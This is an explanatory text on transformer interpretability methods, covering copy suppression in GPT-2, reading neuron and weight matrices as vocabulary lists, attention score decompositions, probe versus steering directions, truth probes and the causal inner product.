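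One reason is that GPT-2 ties its weights, so the same vector has to represent a token at the input and score it at the output. The first MLP can write a separate representation of the input for later layers to use. Earlier studies had found that the first MLP's output often matters more than the embedding when a later component depends on the token's identity. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences about two people and found that removing any single MLP did little harm unless it was the first.

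McDougall and colleagues also subtracted the original embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP wrote its output. The average loss on 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, so later layers seem to need the raw embedding very little. Leaving it in the stream may even make predictions slightly worse, since with tied weights it raises the logit of the current token.

The replacement is still an approximation of what a head receives. For tokens that the head they studied attended to strongly, McDougall and colleagues kept only the part of the head's key input that lay along the effective embedding. The average attention in these cases was 0.21, and the median change was −0.09. The median loss of attention fell to 0.06 when they instead used the residual vector just before the head from a run where each position could attend only to itself and to the start of the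 text.

### Copy suppression

In prompts like the Mary and John example in the previous section, some heads counteract the name movers by lowering the logit of "Mary", the correct answer. *Interpretability in the Wild* suggests that these "negative name movers" help limit the model's loss when it is wrong.

McDougall and colleagues reinterpreted them by studying one such head, L10H7 (head 7 of layer 10, counting from 0), on ordinary web text. In their explanation, earlier components predict a word that has already appeared, and L10H7 attends to that earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again, and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. In the sentence about Mary and John, the repeated word is the right answer, so the same behaviour looks like a mistake or a hedge.

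To test the last step, they computed the OV circuit from the effective embedding, $W_U W_{OV}\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten tokens whose logits fell most. Most of the clearest exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". On real text, in 78.2% of cases where the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed.

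The attention step needs a different QK circuit, because the query should respond to the token that the model is predicting, which may not be the token at that position. The table $W_U W_{QK}\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$ therefore has unembedding rows on the query side. For 95.7% of tokens, the highest score in the row was for the same token on the key side. The match was much weaker with effective embeddings on both sides. This makes it less likely that the head was simply matching similar vectors, which was a possible explanation because GPT-2's embeddings and unembeddings are identical.

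This table treats a row of $W_U$, normally a reading direction, as if it were the content of a residual vector. That is reasonable if earlier heads write predicted tokens along those rows, but we can't tell from the weights alone whether they do. McDougall and colleagues tested this on running text, with mixed results. Recomputing each attention score from only the part of the query input along the relevant unembedding row preserved 25% of the head's effect on the output. Including related words and fitting a scale and an offset for each token raised this to 61%.

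Their main result comes from a less strict test. They kept the head's output only from the 5% of source tokens that the logit lens predicted most strongly at the attending position, and only the part of each output that lowered the source token's own logit. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect, measured by KL divergence and compared with replacing its output by an average. By other measures, the same test preserved 82% of the net effect on the loss but only 45% of the average absolute change in loss. L10H7 scored highest, but the two restrictions also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, so a high score isn't specific to copy suppression.

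The evidence is strong that L10H7 mainly suppresses repeated predictions, but weaker that it responds only to the unembedding row. Hedging may be part of why training produces such heads, since L10H7 makes the model less overconfident and McDougall and colleagues say they don't know why copy suppression forms. They found similar heads in GPT-2 medium and weaker examples in Pythia models, which don't tie their weights.

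The finding also explains some of the self-repair described in the previous section. When researchers delete the name movers, the negative heads have less to suppress, so they hurt the correct answer less. L10H7 and one other negative head account for 39% of the self-repair on these prompts.

### Splitting an attention score into parts

The QK circuit explains an attention score in terms of the tokens at two positions. In later layers, the residual vectors contain much more than information about the tokens, and newer methods look for the parts of those vectors that produced the score.

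Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, use the singular value decomposition of $W_{QK}$, extended to include the biases. It turns the score between positions $i$ and $j$ into a sum,

$$s_{ij} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k^T x_i)(v_k^T x_j),$$

with at most 64 terms for a head in GPT-2 small. Each $u_k$ is a reading direction at the attending position and each $v_k$ is one at the source. A term is large and positive only if both vectors have a strong component along their directions, with matching signs.

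The method decides which terms of the attention score matter by discarding the largest set whose sum is zero or less. Suppose the terms are 5, 3, 0.5, −0.2 and −0.6. The last three add up to −0.3, so the method keeps 5 and 3, which approximates the true score of 7.7 as 8. On 256 prompts about two people, it usually kept 20 or fewer terms, and often only two or three. The kept terms can differ between inputs, so looking only at the largest singular values of the weights could miss the terms in use.

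Changing the coordinates of queries and keys doesn't affect this decomposition, since it uses only $W_{QK}$ and the bias terms of the score. It does depend on angles in the residual stream, because the $u_k$ must be perpendicular to one another, as must the $v_k$. In a model with rotary position embeddings, the matrix between the two residual vectors changes with the distance between the two tokens, so each distance would need its own decomposition.

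Singular directions come from the weights and needn't correspond to anything a person would recognise. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding recognisable subspaces. The method splits the joint space of queries and keys into low-rank components, and attention is high when features of the query and key align within one of them. After testing it in a simplified setting, Lee and colleagues used it in large language models to find subspaces for semantic categories and for binding (tracking which items belong together).

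Another approach starts from a learned dictionary of features, a large set of directions chosen so that each activation is roughly a sum of a few of them. If $x_i \approx \sum_a c_a f_a$ and $x_j \approx \sum_b d_b g_b$, then

$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_{a,b} c_a d_b\, f_a^T W_{QK}\, g_b.$$

Each term belongs to a pair of features, one at the query position and one at the key position. If either feature is absent, the term disappears, so dividing its credit between the query and the key makes no sense. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through such pairs and adds the results to attribution graphs, which trace how features lead to an output.

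In a 2026 example on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, a head attends from "gleam" back to the line break after "dream". In a head that copies exact repetitions, the leading feature pairs would match "the current token is X" with "the token after X". In this head, the pairs involved a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, which suggests that it matches rhymes as well as repeated words.

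Features can also replace tokens in the QK and OV tables. *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams*, a LessWrong post, does this for layer 13 of a Gemma 2 model, using a dictionary of about 16,000 features from the layer before. A feature table suits a middle layer better than a token table, but the results depend on the dictionary, and the table omits any part of an activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

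All these methods can give misleading results when applied to a single score. A pair that adds 5 to the score of every position looks important but has no effect on where the head attends. It is safer to split the difference between two scores from the same query:

$$s_{ij} - s_{ik} = x_i^T W_{QK}(x_j - x_k).$$

McDougall and colleagues did this for L10H7's preference for the correct name over the other name. The largest contributions came from two name movers on the query side and from the first MLP on the key side, as their account of copy suppression predicts. But the part of the name movers' output perpendicular to the correct name's unembedding row mattered slightly more than the part along it, and they don't know what that perpendicular part represents.

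## Reading neurons and weight matrices as words

The OV and QK tables translate an attention head's weights into tokens without running the model. The same approach works for an MLP neuron, but its input and output weights need different translations because the input weights are a reading direction and the output weights are a writing direction.

Suppose the three-token model has a neuron with input weights (1, 0) and output weights (0, 1). We can take dot products with either matrix:

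| Weights | With the embeddings of A, B, C | With the unembedding rows of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Input (1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, −1) |
| Output (0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, −1) |

The embeddings show that the neuron responds to A and C. Someone who compared the input weights with the unembedding rows instead would conclude that it detects B, the only token whose embedding doesn't affect it.

For the output weights, $W_U$ is the natural choice because a neuron with activation $m$ directly changes the logits by $m\,W_U w_{out}$, ignoring the final normalisation. The input weights act on the residual vector at the neuron's layer, which resembles a token embedding only near the start of the network. In later layers, vectors that the model produces there are a better choice than token embeddings.

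Many newer models have gated MLPs, in which each neuron has two reading directions and multiplies their results. When the product is negative, the neuron promotes the tokens at the bottom of its output list, so both ends of the list matter.

### Output weights that promote related words

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, tested the idea that an MLP's input weights act as keys and its output weights as values. To test the keys, they took 160 neurons from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and collected the 25 beginnings of training sentences that most activated each neuron. Annotators found at least one pattern for every neuron, such as text about TV shows.

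"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" multiplied each neuron's value (its output weights) by the unembedding and checked whether the top word was the one that followed the neuron's most activating text. This almost never happened in layers 1 to 10, but the rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers. Guessing at random from the vocabulary would give 0.0004%, but that is a weak baseline because always predicting "the" would also beat it. Pairing each neuron's output weights with another neuron's text would be a stricter comparison.

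Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, tested whether the words a neuron promotes are related. Annotators looked for patterns shared by at least four of a neuron's top 30 words. One GPT-2 neuron's top words included "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi". Annotators did the same for random vectors with the same mean and standard deviation as the neurons' vectors, and for the outputs of whole MLP layers.

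| Source of the list | Top words that fit a pattern, GPT-2 small | Wikipedia model |
|---|---|---|
| single neurons | 36.7% | 55.1% |
| random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |
| whole MLP outputs | 11.8% | 19.7% |

The figures for neurons and whole outputs exclude patterns of function words or punctuation. People found patterns in neurons clearly more often than chance would predict, but the results for random vectors show how easily people find themes in meaningless lists. Whole outputs are harder to read because each is a sum over hundreds of active neurons.

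Geva and colleagues say that a neuron raises a token's probability whenever it contributes positively to that token's logit. But a token's probability depends on its logit relative to the others, so it is better to first subtract the neuron's average contribution over the vocabulary. This doesn't change the order of the tokens.

More recently, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues for reading MLPs this way, comparing them with learned dictionaries of features.

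### Transpose or pseudo-inverse

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended vocabulary readings to all weight matrices, working mainly with GPT-2 medium. Their starting point for a reading direction $y$ is that the logit lens turns a residual vector $x$ into the logits $z = W_U x$, leaving out normalisation. The pseudo-inverse $W_U^+$ recovers $x$ from $z$, so

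$$y^T x = (y^T W_U^+)\,z.$$

The list $y^T W_U^+$ has one number per token, which is the exact weight of that token's logit in the neuron's input. The simpler alternative, called the transpose reading, is $W_U y$, which takes the dot product of $y$ with each unembedding row.

For the toy neuron's input weights (1, 0), the pseudo-inverse gives (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3), and the transpose gives (0, 1, −1). A residual vector of (2, 1) has the logits (1, 2, −3). The dot product of these logits with the pseudo-inverse's result is 2, which is the neuron's true input, but their dot product with the transpose's result is 5.

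Dar and colleagues still prefer the transpose for interpretation, because people read only the top of a word list. They projected 300 random vectors, kept only the 1,000 largest entries of each projection, and compared the resulting dot products with the true ones. The similarity was 0.83 with the transpose and 0.10 with the pseudo-inverse. The pseudo-inverse did better when many more entries were kept, so it suits calculations that use the whole vector.

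Dar and colleagues used the pseudo-inverse to pass hidden states from GPT-2 medium to the last three layers of a smaller GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned to classify movie reviews. Three of 11 attempts reached about 70% accuracy, and the others were not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

The transpose also depends on angles in the residual stream. Stretching an axis and adjusting the weights to compensate can change $W_U y$, but it leaves $y^T W_U^+$ and the embedding reading $W_E^T y$ unchanged. In a model with normalisation, only rotations are possible, and they leave all three lists unchanged.

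Other experiments by Dar and colleagues support vocabulary readings in general. After projection, the layers of two BERT models trained from different random seeds matched up in order, whereas comparing the raw weights gave results that looked random. In GPT-2 medium, a neuron's input and output word lists overlapped more than those of shuffled pairs, but for only about 5% of neurons did the two lists share at least 15% of their top 100 words. Low overlap isn't evidence against the method, since a neuron can detect one thing and promote another.

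Their fine-tuning result is more puzzling. The changes that fine-tuning made to neurons' input weights and to $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ often gave sentiment words such as "masterpiece" when read with $W_U$. The changes to $W_{out}$ and $W_O$ did not, although these matrices write to the stream and reading them with $W_U$ is better justified in theory.

### What weight tying hides

In GPT-2, $W_U = W_E^T$, so the transpose reading of a neuron's input weights is identical to the embedding reading. The same calculation can therefore be interpreted as showing which current tokens activate the neuron or which predicted tokens do. In a model with separate matrices, the readings give two lists of tokens, and the researcher has to choose between them.

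Models in the same family can differ in whether they tie their embeddings. Lopardo and colleagues note that Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters do, while those with 8 billion or more don't.

Lopardo and colleagues also tested their explanation of why tied embeddings resemble an untied model's output matrix. They recorded the gradients during the first 1,000 training steps of a tied OLMo-1B and found that about 70% of the total came from the output side. They then trained another copy with the input-side gradients multiplied by 5. After 10,000 steps, the tied matrix's similarity to an untied input matrix was 0.222, compared with 0.216 without the change, and its similarity to the untied output matrix was 0.369, compared with 0.384. Both shifts are in the predicted direction, but they are tiny and come from a single run per setting.

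Tying may harm early layers. At the input layer, a tuned lens's prediction differed from the model's final prediction by about 9.2 bits in the tied OLMo-1B and 7.0 bits in the untied version. Lopardo and colleagues acknowledge that later layers may compensate for this.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) takes into account whether a model ties its embedding and unembedding matrices when choosing layers. It studies layers 4 and 18 of Gemma-2-2B, which ties them, and layers 18 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B, which does not, because the stream there is closer to the unembedding. The paper reads both input and output weights with the unembedding. In Llama, a word in a neuron's input list is therefore more likely to be a prediction already in the stream than the current token.

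### Singular vectors

Singular value decomposition (SVD), which Franco and Crovella apply to $W_{QK}$, also gives directions that we can translate into words. For an attention head,

$$W_{OV} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^T,$$

and the head reads along $v_i$, multiplies by $\sigma_i$ and writes along $u_i$. So $W_U$ suits $u_i$, while $v_i$ needs embeddings or activations from that layer. For $W_{out}$, only the $u_i$ are in the residual stream, and for $W_{in}$, only the $v_i$ are. The other vectors are lists of neurons, and multiplying them by $W_U$ would be meaningless.

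*Six and a half intuitions for SVD*, a LessWrong post, says that the main directions of transformer weights align with interpretable directions in the residual stream. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* makes a similar claim for MLP matrices. *Beyond Components* uses singular directions to split attention heads and MLPs on standard tasks, such as choosing between two names.

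Singular value decomposition doesn't guarantee that each direction has one meaning. Reversing the signs of $u_i$ and $v_i$ together leaves the weight matrix unchanged, so it is arbitrary which end of a word list is the "top". If two singular values are equal, we can rotate their directions together and get an equally valid decomposition with different words. According to the documentation for TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.SVDInterpreter*, numerical instability also makes results inconsistent across devices.

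Looking only at the largest singular values can also miss a lot. *Small Singular Values Matter* compares the singular values of trained weights with those expected from random matrices, and finds that both the largest and the smallest differ clearly.

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, May 2026) applied SVD to the unembedding itself. Each singular vector $u_i$ already has one number per token, so it gives a word list directly. Miyashita read the top 20 tokens for each of the 30 largest singular values, then measured the average cosine similarity between those tokens' unembedding rows.

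| Model | Average similarity | Highest similarity | Tokens in the highest-scoring list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.14 | 0.30 | punctuation and common function words |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39 | 0.88 | English spellings with the old long "s" |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.25 | 0.64 | Korean characters |

Many of these lists are recognisable, including one of software terms in GPT-OSS. But the similarity score is partly circular, because the method selects tokens whose rows have large components along the same direction, which tends to make the rows similar. Applying the same method to random directions would show how much similarity the selection produces by itself.

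The scores also depend on arbitrary choices in the weights, because Miyashita decomposes the stored matrix without first merging in the gain or subtracting the average row. The largest singular value is 3.8 times the second in Gemma and 5.9 times the second in Qwen. An offset shared by all rows may partly explain these large ratios.

Miyashita attributes Gemma's old spellings to a large volume of historical text in the training data. Another possible explanation is that these tokens were rare in training, so their rows stayed similar. Avrahamy and colleagues exclude known under-trained tokens from their analysis because the extreme lengths of these tokens distort the search.

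Miyashita also reports that Qwen's lists contain ethically inappropriate words both before and after instruction tuning, and proposes the method as a safety check before release. The method can show which words' scores would rise together if the final vector pointed in a certain direction, but not how often the model produces such a vector.

### Detecting without naming

Instead of interpreting ordinary neurons, one can train a model whose units are easier to read. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, July 2026) does this with a 12-layer model of 125 million parameters. Each MLP unit computes two values between 0 and 1, $p$ and $q$, and outputs either $pq$ ("p and q") or $p(1-q)$ ("p but not q"). Its output weights remain unrestricted.

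Training adds a penalty of $v(1-v)$ to push each value $v$ towards 0 or 1. The average penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}[v(1-v)] = \mu(1-\mu) - \mathrm{Var}(v),$$

where $\mu$ is the average of $v$. A value that is always 1 has no penalty, and neither does one that switches between 0 and 1 depending on the text. With this penalty alone, most values became constant and only 2% remained useful detectors. Oskin therefore added a second penalty for values that vary too little. After a further change, which let each unit mix in some ordinary GELU, 78% were selective, meaning that they were usually close to 0 or 1 and varied with the input.

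Naming the units was harder, since only 38.7% had output weights that the unembedding mapped to a recognisable category of words. Allowing either the unembedding or a tuned lens raised this to 65.3%. A word list can therefore be unreadable because the readout is wrong for the layer, although with a tuned lens some of the words may come from the lens rather than from the unit's weights.

The gap between 78% and 65.3% doesn't directly measure how many functions lack a name. A unit that responds to an arbitrary collection of texts would count as selective, even if nobody could describe what it detects. The count also depends on the threshold for variation, and the results come from one training run.

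Oskin also gives evidence against using raw embeddings to read input weights in the middle layers. To make a unit detect "king" and "France" together, he used the difference between average activations with and without each word, because the token embeddings are not selective at that depth. The combined unit responded only when both words were present.

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* applies the idea of a legible model to individual weights. It uses an automated pipeline to test whether explanations of those weights hold across the full training distribution.

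### Telling a meaningful list from a chance one

The distribution of a neuron's scores across tokens gives a first indication of whether the neuron encodes a single concept. If a neuron strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the rest, its scores have high kurtosis. Avrahamy and colleagues compared neurons already known to encode single concepts with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron ranked at the 90th percentile for kurtosis in Llama-2-7B and the 95th in OLMo-7B.

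The ROTATE method searches for directions that stay close to a neuron's weights but have higher kurtosis. After each search it hides the main tokens and starts again, so one neuron can yield several word lists. High kurtosis alone can't validate these lists, because the method selects for it.

The researchers therefore tested the input lists on new texts. A language model described each direction using its top words and most activating texts, then wrote 40 examples that matched the description and 40 that didn't. The description passed if the matching examples activated the neuron significantly more than the others. Between 46% and 71% passed, depending on the model and layer, compared with 17–25% for the random baseline. A simpler method, which repeatedly took the top words from the neuron's original list, did no better than chance on Gemma. Because the descriptions also drew on the activating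 texts, a control without those texts would show how much the word lists contribute.

Random vectors should go through the same procedure as real ones, and annotators shouldn't know which is which. Vectors drawn from a normal distribution are a reasonable start, but random mixtures of real neurons from the same layer would be stricter because they preserve the directions that are common in that layer. For claims that a neuron's input and output are related, shuffled pairs are the better comparison.

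The best test of an output-side reading is to change the neuron and see whether the predicted words change. Geva and colleagues increased the activations of ten selected GPT-2 neurons and reduced the toxicity of its text by almost half. Such a test should also measure unrelated outputs, since editing a readable neuron may change those too. In Oskin's model, editing units whose output weights had a recognisable name tended to cause more side effects. How sharply and rarely a unit fired better predicted whether an edit would stay local.

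## Probe directions, steering vectors and dictionary features

In addition to the reading and writing directions in a model's weights, researchers use directions that they compute from activations. A linear probe is a classifier that detects a concept from the dot product of an activation with a list of weights, so those weights are a reading direction. An experimenter adds a steering vector to an activation to change the model's behaviour, so it is a writing direction. Both are lists of $d$ numbers, and some studies add a trained probe's weights to the residual stream, which can change more than the concept the probe detects.

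### A direction that detects one concept and changes two

Suppose that a two-dimensional residual stream holds two concepts in amounts $a$ and $b$:

$$h = a\,(1, 0) + b\,(1, 1) = (a+b,\ b).$$

The writing directions are (1, 0) and (1, 1). A reading direction for $a$ alone must have a dot product of 1 with the first and 0 with the second, which gives (1, −1). Adding (1, −1) to $h$ gives $(a+b+1,\ b-1)$, so $b$ falls by 1 and $a$ rises by 2.

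| Direction | Dot product with $h$ | Effect of adding it to $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | $a + b$ | $a$ rises by 1 |
| (1, −1) | $a$ | $a$ rises by 2, $b$ falls by 1 |

Here (1, 0) is a good steering vector but a poor detector, and (1, −1) is a good detector but a poor steering vector. The two vectors would point the same way if the concepts' writing directions were perpendicular. Both are correct directions for the same concept, yet their cosine similarity is 0.71. A low cosine between a probe and a steering vector therefore doesn't show that they concern different concepts.

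The two kinds of direction also behave differently under a change of coordinates. If every activation $h$ becomes $Ah$, then

$$v \to Av \quad \text{(writing)}, \qquad w \to A^{-T}w \quad \text{(reading)},$$

which keeps every score $w^T h$ the same. For example, stretching the first axis by 2 turns the writing direction (1, 0) into (2, 0) and the reading direction (1, −1) into (0.5, −1). Adding the writing direction still raises $a$ by exactly 1. But adding the reading direction now raises $a$ by 1.25 instead of 2.

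Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, no rule for turning reading directions into writing directions works the same way in every coordinate system. Choosing an inner product, which defines lengths and angles, gives one rule for this conversion. If the inner product is $\langle x, y\rangle = x^T M y$ for a matrix $M$, the reading direction $w$ becomes the writing direction $M^{-1}w$. Adding a probe's weights directly amounts to choosing the Euclidean inner product, where $M$ is the identity.

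In a residual stream with normalisation, the only function-preserving changes are rotations and uniform scaling, so the Euclidean choice gives a consistent direction. It can still be the wrong one, since rotating the example doesn't stop the probe's direction from lowering $b$. The matrix that works here is

$$M^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which turns (1, −1) into (1, 0) and (0, 1), the reading direction for $b$, into (1, 1). It is also the covariance matrix of $h$ when $a$ and $b$ vary independently with variance 1, so data can help us find the right conversion.

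### Three ways to find a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for directions that separate true statements from false ones in LLaMA-2 models. They compared several methods, including these three:

- Logistic regression finds the weights that best predict the labels.
- The difference of class means is $\theta = \mu_+ - \mu_-$, the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones.
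- The covariance-corrected probe is $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations around their class means. In the words of *How well do truth probes generalise?*, this accounts for "interference with other features".

In the example, let $a$ stand for truth, averaging 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let $b$ average 0 for both. If $a$ and $b$ vary independently with variance 1 within each class, the difference of means is (2, 0), which is the writing direction for $a$, and the corrected probe is (2, −2), which is the reading direction. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the corrected direction given unlimited data and the same covariance in both classes.

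To test which directions change the model's answers, the researchers trained probes on statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and applied them to statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The model saw a few labelled examples, then a new statement, and had to answer TRUE or FALSE. They added the probe's direction when the statement was false and subtracted it when it was true. A score of 0 means no effect, and a score of 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones, or called true statements false as confidently as it did false ones.

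| Training text | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cities | logistic | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| cities | means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| cities and their negations | logistic | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| cities and their negations | means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| likely and unlikely text | logistic | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
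| likely and unlikely text | means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13B model, the difference of means had a far larger effect than logistic regression, although the truth probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. We would expect this from the two-concept example. In the 70B model, the gap was much smaller, and logistic regression trained on cities was slightly better at turning true into false. Truth may overlap less with other features in the larger model, but the experiment doesn't test this.

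Part of the gap may also come from the vectors' different lengths. The researchers scaled each vector so that, by the probe's own score, it would move the average false statement to the average true one. For the difference of means, this gives $\theta$ itself. For a logistic probe, it gives the projection of $\theta$ onto the probe's line, which is usually shorter than $\theta$ and never longer. Repeating the comparison with vectors of equal length would show how much of the gap comes from direction alone.

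The last two rows of the table show that successful steering doesn't prove a direction represents truth. The probes in those rows were trained to separate text with a likely last token from text with an unlikely one, and they classify truth poorly on many datasets. Yet their difference of means still changed many answers. Truth and probability are strongly correlated in the Spanish statements (0.95), which may explain the effect, though Marks and Tegmark say they don't know the reason.

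Such correlations also affect the difference of means. If $b$ averages 0.5 for true statements and −0.5 for false ones, the difference becomes (3, 1), and adding it raises both $a$ and $b$. The corrected probe becomes (2, −1), which computes $2a + b$. Better training data can help. Likely text tends to be true among the statements about cities but false among their negations, and training on both improved the difference of means in both models. The same approach didn't help with number comparisons, where adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones lowered the 13B scores from 0.71 and 0.79 to 0.26 and 0.53.

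*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) cites another study of truthfulness in which probe weights steered much worse than activation differences. So there is reasonable evidence for preferring differences of means when steering, at least for truth in models of this generation.

### The length of a vector and the removal of a concept

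The length of a difference of means matters when we add the vector to an activation but not when we remove the activation's component along it, as the refusal example from Yao and colleagues shows. Steering methods differ in how they set this length. Contrastive Activation Addition gives vectors for different behaviours the same length within a layer but doesn't adjust for the growth of activations across layers. Activation Addition doesn't rescale its vectors. A steering strength of 2 therefore means different things in the two methods, and reporting the length of the added vector relative to that of a typical activation at that layer is more informative.

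Removing a concept requires both a reading and a writing direction. If $w$ reads the concept, $v$ writes it, and $w^T v = 1$, the edit is

$$h' = h - (w^T h)\,v.$$

Using the same direction for both jobs causes errors in the two-concept example:

| What we remove | New vector | New $a$ | New $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| everything along the line of (1, 0) | $(0,\ b)$ | $-b$ | $b$ |
| everything along the line of (1, −1) | $(b + a/2,\ b + a/2)$ | 0 | $b + a/2$ |
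| $a$ times (1, 0), with $a$ measured by (1, −1) | $(b,\ b)$ | 0 | $b$ |

The first edit removes the component along the correct steering vector but leaves some of $a$ readable. The second removes $a$ but changes $b$.

### The causal inner product

A model's last layer offers a way to find the conversion without choosing it by hand, because the unembedding supplies a reading direction for every word. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, build their theory on this. They write the probability of the next word $y$ after a context $x$ as

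$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)^T \gamma(y)\big),$$

where $\lambda(x)$, the context embedding, is the final normalised vector and $\gamma(y)$ is the word's row of $W_U$.

In this theory, a concept is something that can vary on its own, such as gender (male to female). Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently of each other. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not separable, because a word can't be both French and Russian.

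A concept can have a direction in each space. It has one in unembedding space if differences such as $\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})$ and $\gamma(\text{woman}) - \gamma(\text{man})$ all point the same way. It has one in context-embedding space if the same is true of the embedding differences between contexts that differ only in that concept, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,".

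Park and colleagues prove that the unembedding direction $\gamma_W$ of a concept $W$ is a reading direction. If two words differ only in $W$, the log-odds between them are $\lambda^T\gamma_W$ times a positive number that depends on the pair. The context direction $\lambda_W$ is a writing direction. Adding it to $\lambda$ raises the odds of the concept and leaves the odds of every causally separable concept unchanged.

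A causal inner product is one that makes the unembedding directions of causally separable concepts perpendicular. The central theorem is that, if there are enough separable concepts to span the space, this inner product turns each $\gamma_W$ into $\lambda_W$. To find one, Park and colleagues assume that for a word drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, the value of one concept says little about the value of a separable one. For example, knowing that the word is French shouldn't reveal much about its gender. This leads them to

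$$\lambda_W = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\gamma_W,$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance of the unembedding rows over the vocabulary.

Here is the calculation for four words, with the same directions as before:

| Word | Unembedding row |
|---|---|
| king | (−1, 0) |
| queen | (1, −2) |
| roi | (−1, 2) |
| reine | (1, 0) |

Both gender differences are (2, −2) and both language differences are (0, 2). If we add the gender reading direction, (1, −1), to the final vector, the logit of "queen" rises by 4 relative to "king", but the logit of "roi" falls by 2 relative to "king". The covariance of the rows and its inverse are

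$$\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The inverse turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Adding (1, 0) raises "queen" by 2 relative to "king" and does not change "roi" relative to "king". Earlier we used the covariance of activations to convert a reading direction. Here we use the inverse covariance of the reading directions, which in this example is the same matrix.

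The assumptions leave $d$ numbers free, so they don't determine a unique inner product. Park and colleagues take the simplest choice. The other choices rescale concepts relative to one another, which matters for vectors that mix several concepts.

Park and colleagues also argue that training gives no obvious reason to trust Euclidean angles, since the model's probabilities don't determine them. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, suggest why Euclidean geometry often works anyway. In their simplified model of next-token prediction, gradient descent can give independent concepts almost perpendicular directions.

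### What the experiments tested

Park and colleagues tested their theory on LLaMA-2 7B with 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, gender and pairs of languages. For each concept, they used a list of word pairs in which every word is a single token. To avoid circularity, they estimated the concept's direction without the pair they were testing. The held-out pairs aligned with the direction much better than random pairs did for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part.

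Under the estimated inner product, the directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, while those for related concepts, such as different verb forms, overlapped more. The direction from French to Spanish also separated random passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias, while the gender direction, as expected, did not.

To steer the model, they converted the unembedding directions and added them to the final vectors of prompts such as "Long live the". The gender direction made "queen" more likely relative to "king" and left the choice between "King" and "king" almost unchanged. At higher strengths, "queen" became the most likely next word.

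The steering experiment is less independent of the other results than it may seem. No layer comes after the vector that the researchers changed, so the change in a logit difference is exactly

$$\alpha\,\big(\gamma(y_1) - \gamma(y_0)\big)^T\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\gamma_W,$$

where $\alpha$ is the steering strength. This is the causal inner product between a word pair and the concept's direction, so the side effects are small whenever the two are nearly perpendicular. At a middle layer, the outcome would also depend on how later layers respond.

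### Criticism of the orthogonality results

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the orthogonality Park and colleagues report occurs practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that random directions in high-dimensional spaces are already nearly orthogonal. The causal inner product amounts to measuring ordinary angles after whitening, a change of coordinates that makes the covariance equal to the identity, and whitening can make even random vectors nearly orthogonal.

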